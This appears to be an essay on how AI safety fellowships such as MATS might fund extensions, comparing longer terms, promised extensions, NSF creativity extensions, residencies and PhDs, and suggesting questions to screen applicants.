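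The unsigned analysis of MATS data does separate extended fellows from those who stopped after the main phase. Among survey respondents from cohorts 5 to 7, 34 of 36 extended fellows said they worked for an AI safety organisation, as did 26 of the 27 others. These figures don't suggest that extensions improve careers, but alumni without jobs may not have replied, so the survey can't rule out a benefit.

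MATS has since changed a good deal. After spring 2024, it planned more career coaching and clearer research management. In its 2026 job advertisement, MATS describes an extension with its own staff, workshops, professional-development sessions and a formal process for leaving. A comparable follow-up of a recent cohort would show whether the changes worked, but MATS doesn't appear to have published one.

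### A longer term or an earlier promise

The simplest alternative is to make the first term eight months long for everyone. A fellow could then plan a large project in week one, without having to persuade reviewers in week five. The best argument for a long term is that mentors would also stay fully involved, because fellows most need advice on hard questions.

The main argument against an eight-month term is that bad matches would last that long too. Newcomers often don't know which problems suit them, and a ten-week term lets fellow and mentor part without much harm. A long term would also exclude people who can take only a summer away from a job or degree. At two hours a week, each fellow would need about 70 hours of mentoring, compared with 33 under the assumptions above.

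A programme could instead keep the short term and promise everyone an extension at the start. Most fellows already get one, so the promise would add only the cost of extending the rest. In summer 2025, 23 of the 98 MATS fellows didn't continue. Six-month extensions for all 23 would cost at most $2.2 million at autumn 2026 rates, and some would have turned them down.

Promising an extension helps fellows who would choose a harder question if they were sure of having time for it. But it doesn't stop others from spending that time on the first paper, and it commits the programme to people whose work has gone badly for reasons unrelated to risk. A programme could reduce these problems by promising the extension only to fellows who choose a harder question with their mentor's agreement, and by reviewing whether they seriously attempted it. Promising ten such fellows a full year each would cost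 up to $1.9 million.

### Money reserved for harder questions

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, has separate arrangements for finishing a project and for widening its scope. Under NSF's *Chapter VI*, a researcher who needs more time for "adequate completion of the original scope of work" can usually extend a grant once by up to 12 months, using money already awarded. NSF may also add a small supplement for the same purpose.

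A "special creativity" extension, by contrast, pays for up to two more years of "adventurous, 'high-risk'" research in the same general area, even if the original grant didn't cover that research. An NSF programme officer recommends researchers for the extension based on their progress in the first two years, and they don't normally apply themselves. They learn about the extension a year before the original grant ends.

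This design is appealing for AI safety because it rewards a change of research question. A fellow doesn't have to disguise a harder question as the last part of a paper, and someone who only needs to finish can say so. The year's notice also leaves time to plan. A ten-week fellowship can't give that much notice, but it could tell fellows its decision in week six.

The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as adventurous, and funders have other goals. NSF's *Use-Inspired Creativity Extension for the Bioeconomy (UICREX-Bioeconomy)*, a now-closed call for biotechnology projects, used the special creativity rule to fund research with commercial potential. It ruled out projects that would lead only to incremental research and required a report showing significant progress, but it also suggested prototypes and patent applications as suitable activities. These may be commercially risky,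 but they don't necessarily involve a harder scientific question. An AI safety funder could similarly start to favour tools that its partners want.

NSF may also abolish these extensions. According to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, they are removed in the draft rules that NSF released in 2026 to replace its current guide. Comments closed on 24 August. The draft is part of a wide overhaul of federal grants, so it isn't evidence that the extensions failed. NSF's rules also don't show that the extensions made research bolder.

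A fellowship for nurse leaders based at the University of California, Davis, has a smaller scheme, which awarded six former fellows Next Steps Grants of up to $150,000 each over 18 months to expand their fellowship research (Hansen, 2026). For example, Michelle Litchman will work out how to turn a telehealth diabetes course for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people from a research project into a lasting national service. Creating that service is a harder problem in practice, but it isn't obviously a harder research question.

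The timing of the grants is more useful as a model. The nursing fellowship lasts three years, and the first grants went to people from cohorts that had probably finished at least a year earlier, so recipients had time to complete the original project and see what questions remained. But most of them have jobs at universities or hospitals. An AI safety fellow who had to wait a year for a grant would need another income, and might be working on something else by the time it arrived.

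### A doctorate, a residency or a job

A doctorate gives a researcher the most time to work on one problem, usually with a supervisor and a modest income. It also seems to have been easier for the spring 2024 fellows to get than a job at a frontier laboratory, since two of them got the PhD path that was their first choice. But a student has to find a university supervisor who wants to work on the same problem, and may wait most of a year to start. Kidd, MATS's co-director, thinks a computer science PhD is one of the best options for many people whom AI safety organisations reject, but that it can be "deeply unsatisfying" for those who, like him, expect very capable AI soon.

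MATS designed part of its Residency for people in this position. The "Anchor" track is a two-year staff research post for people who don't want a PhD or postdoc. MATS promises residents room for "calculated risks without fear of unconventional outcomes", which is closer to a commitment to tolerate failure than anything it has said about extensions. The "Bridge" track is for experienced researchers, and MATS says applicants might include alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier laboratory. But the Residency expects a substantial body of work from the start, which many fellows lack after ten weeks. Its first residents don't begin until early 2027, so there are no results to judge.

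Direct hiring would spare people a string of temporary posts and give them colleagues and equipment for questions too large for one fellow. But MATS's interviewees said that organisations without enough senior staff mostly hire people who need little supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The trials might get people into jobs sooner, where they could attempt large projects. During the trial, however, candidates would have even more reason to pick an easy question than they do in a ten-week fellowship.

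### Could AI overtake a year-long project?

By the time a twelve-month extension starting in December 2026 ends, the models the fellow studied may be obsolete, or an AI system may be able to do the whole project in a week. This is one argument for fellows to stick to short projects and choose new ones when the field changes.

The people who run MATS take the possibility of fast AI progress seriously. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd gave 2033 as a central estimate for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2028. Both numbers came from the forecasting site Metaculus. AI has improved a great deal since January, so these estimates may already be too conservative.

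Even so, Kidd thinks there is plenty of room for research that would take people decades. AI systems may later be able to do much of that work in a short time, and they will do it better if people have already worked out which questions to ask. This argument depends on AI being good enough at research and safe enough to trust with it. Kidd acknowledges that some researchers think any system capable of doing the work would already be dangerous.

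The argument also favours some long projects over others. If the fellow with the lie classifier spends a year measuring how well it works on one model, a new release could make most of her results irrelevant. If she works instead on how to tell deception from confusion, her method may still work on later models. A person or an AI system could then continue the work after she stops, but only if she also writes up what failed, preferably every couple of months.

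AI tools may reduce the need for extensions by letting fellows do far more in ten weeks. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and engineers increasingly let AI agents build entire features. A fellow whose agent writes the code, reproduces an earlier result and draws the figures could save much of the time now spent on setting up and wrapping up.

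MATS has also raised its compute budget for fellows. It originally advertised $12,000 per fellow for the twelve-week summer 2026 term. The limit for technical streams in winter 2027, also a twelve-week term, is four times as high. MATS doesn't say whether the increase is for AI agents, larger experiments or both.

But newcomers may gain less than experienced researchers. The interviewees said that junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code that someone later has to rewrite, while senior engineers spot the problems. Those interviews were about engineering and took place in late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Faster coding also doesn't shorten a training run or settle whether a model is deceiving anyone.

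If the tools do speed up the first project, widening becomes more feasible, because a fellow could finish the paper in the main phase and spend the whole extension on the harder question. But everyone's papers could instead get longer, as reviewers come to expect more experiments. MATS still acts as though fellows need more time. In the same year that it raised the computing budget, it launched a Residency of up to two years, and it is returning to a twelve-week main phase after a ten-week autumn term.

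Fast progress therefore seems a better reason to divide long projects into stages than to avoid them. A twelve-month extension with a review every three months would let a fellow change course when a new model or tool appears. Reviewers would have to count learning that an approach doesn't work as progress. Otherwise, fellows would treat each review as a deadline for a small paper.

### What to ask an applicant

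A programme can't learn much about ambition by asking applicants whether their plan is ambitious. More specific questions would help it tell completion from widening:

- What did your main-phase project set out to answer, and what will the extension answer that it didn't? An applicant who gives the same question twice is asking for time to finish.
- If all the new experiments failed, would your original claim still stand? If not, they are probably checks on the first paper.
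- How many weeks does that paper still need, and when will you stop working on it?
- What would you do if a conference accepted it tomorrow? Someone who would start an unrelated study of the same size is proposing a second project.
- Which part of the plan couldn't fit into another ten-week fellowship, and why?
- What would make you give up on the harder question, and how soon could you find out?
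- Would the answer still matter if a much better model came out halfway through?

The programme should also ask the mentor, in private, whether they would still endorse the fellow if the extension produced no paper. It could borrow a question from the Residency, where MATS asks Anchor applicants for their strongest evidence that they can take ownership of an open-ended problem. The evidence doesn't have to be publications.

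Applicants will soon learn which answers sound best, so the programme shouldn't punish honest ones. A fellow who needs two months to finish a paper could get two months, for at most $31,360. If half of an 80-person cohort needed only that, giving them two months instead of six would save up to $2.5 million, enough to give 26 others an extra six months for a harder question. They would lose four months of income, though, and some would need it while they looked for work. The programme could cover those months openly with a bridge grant.
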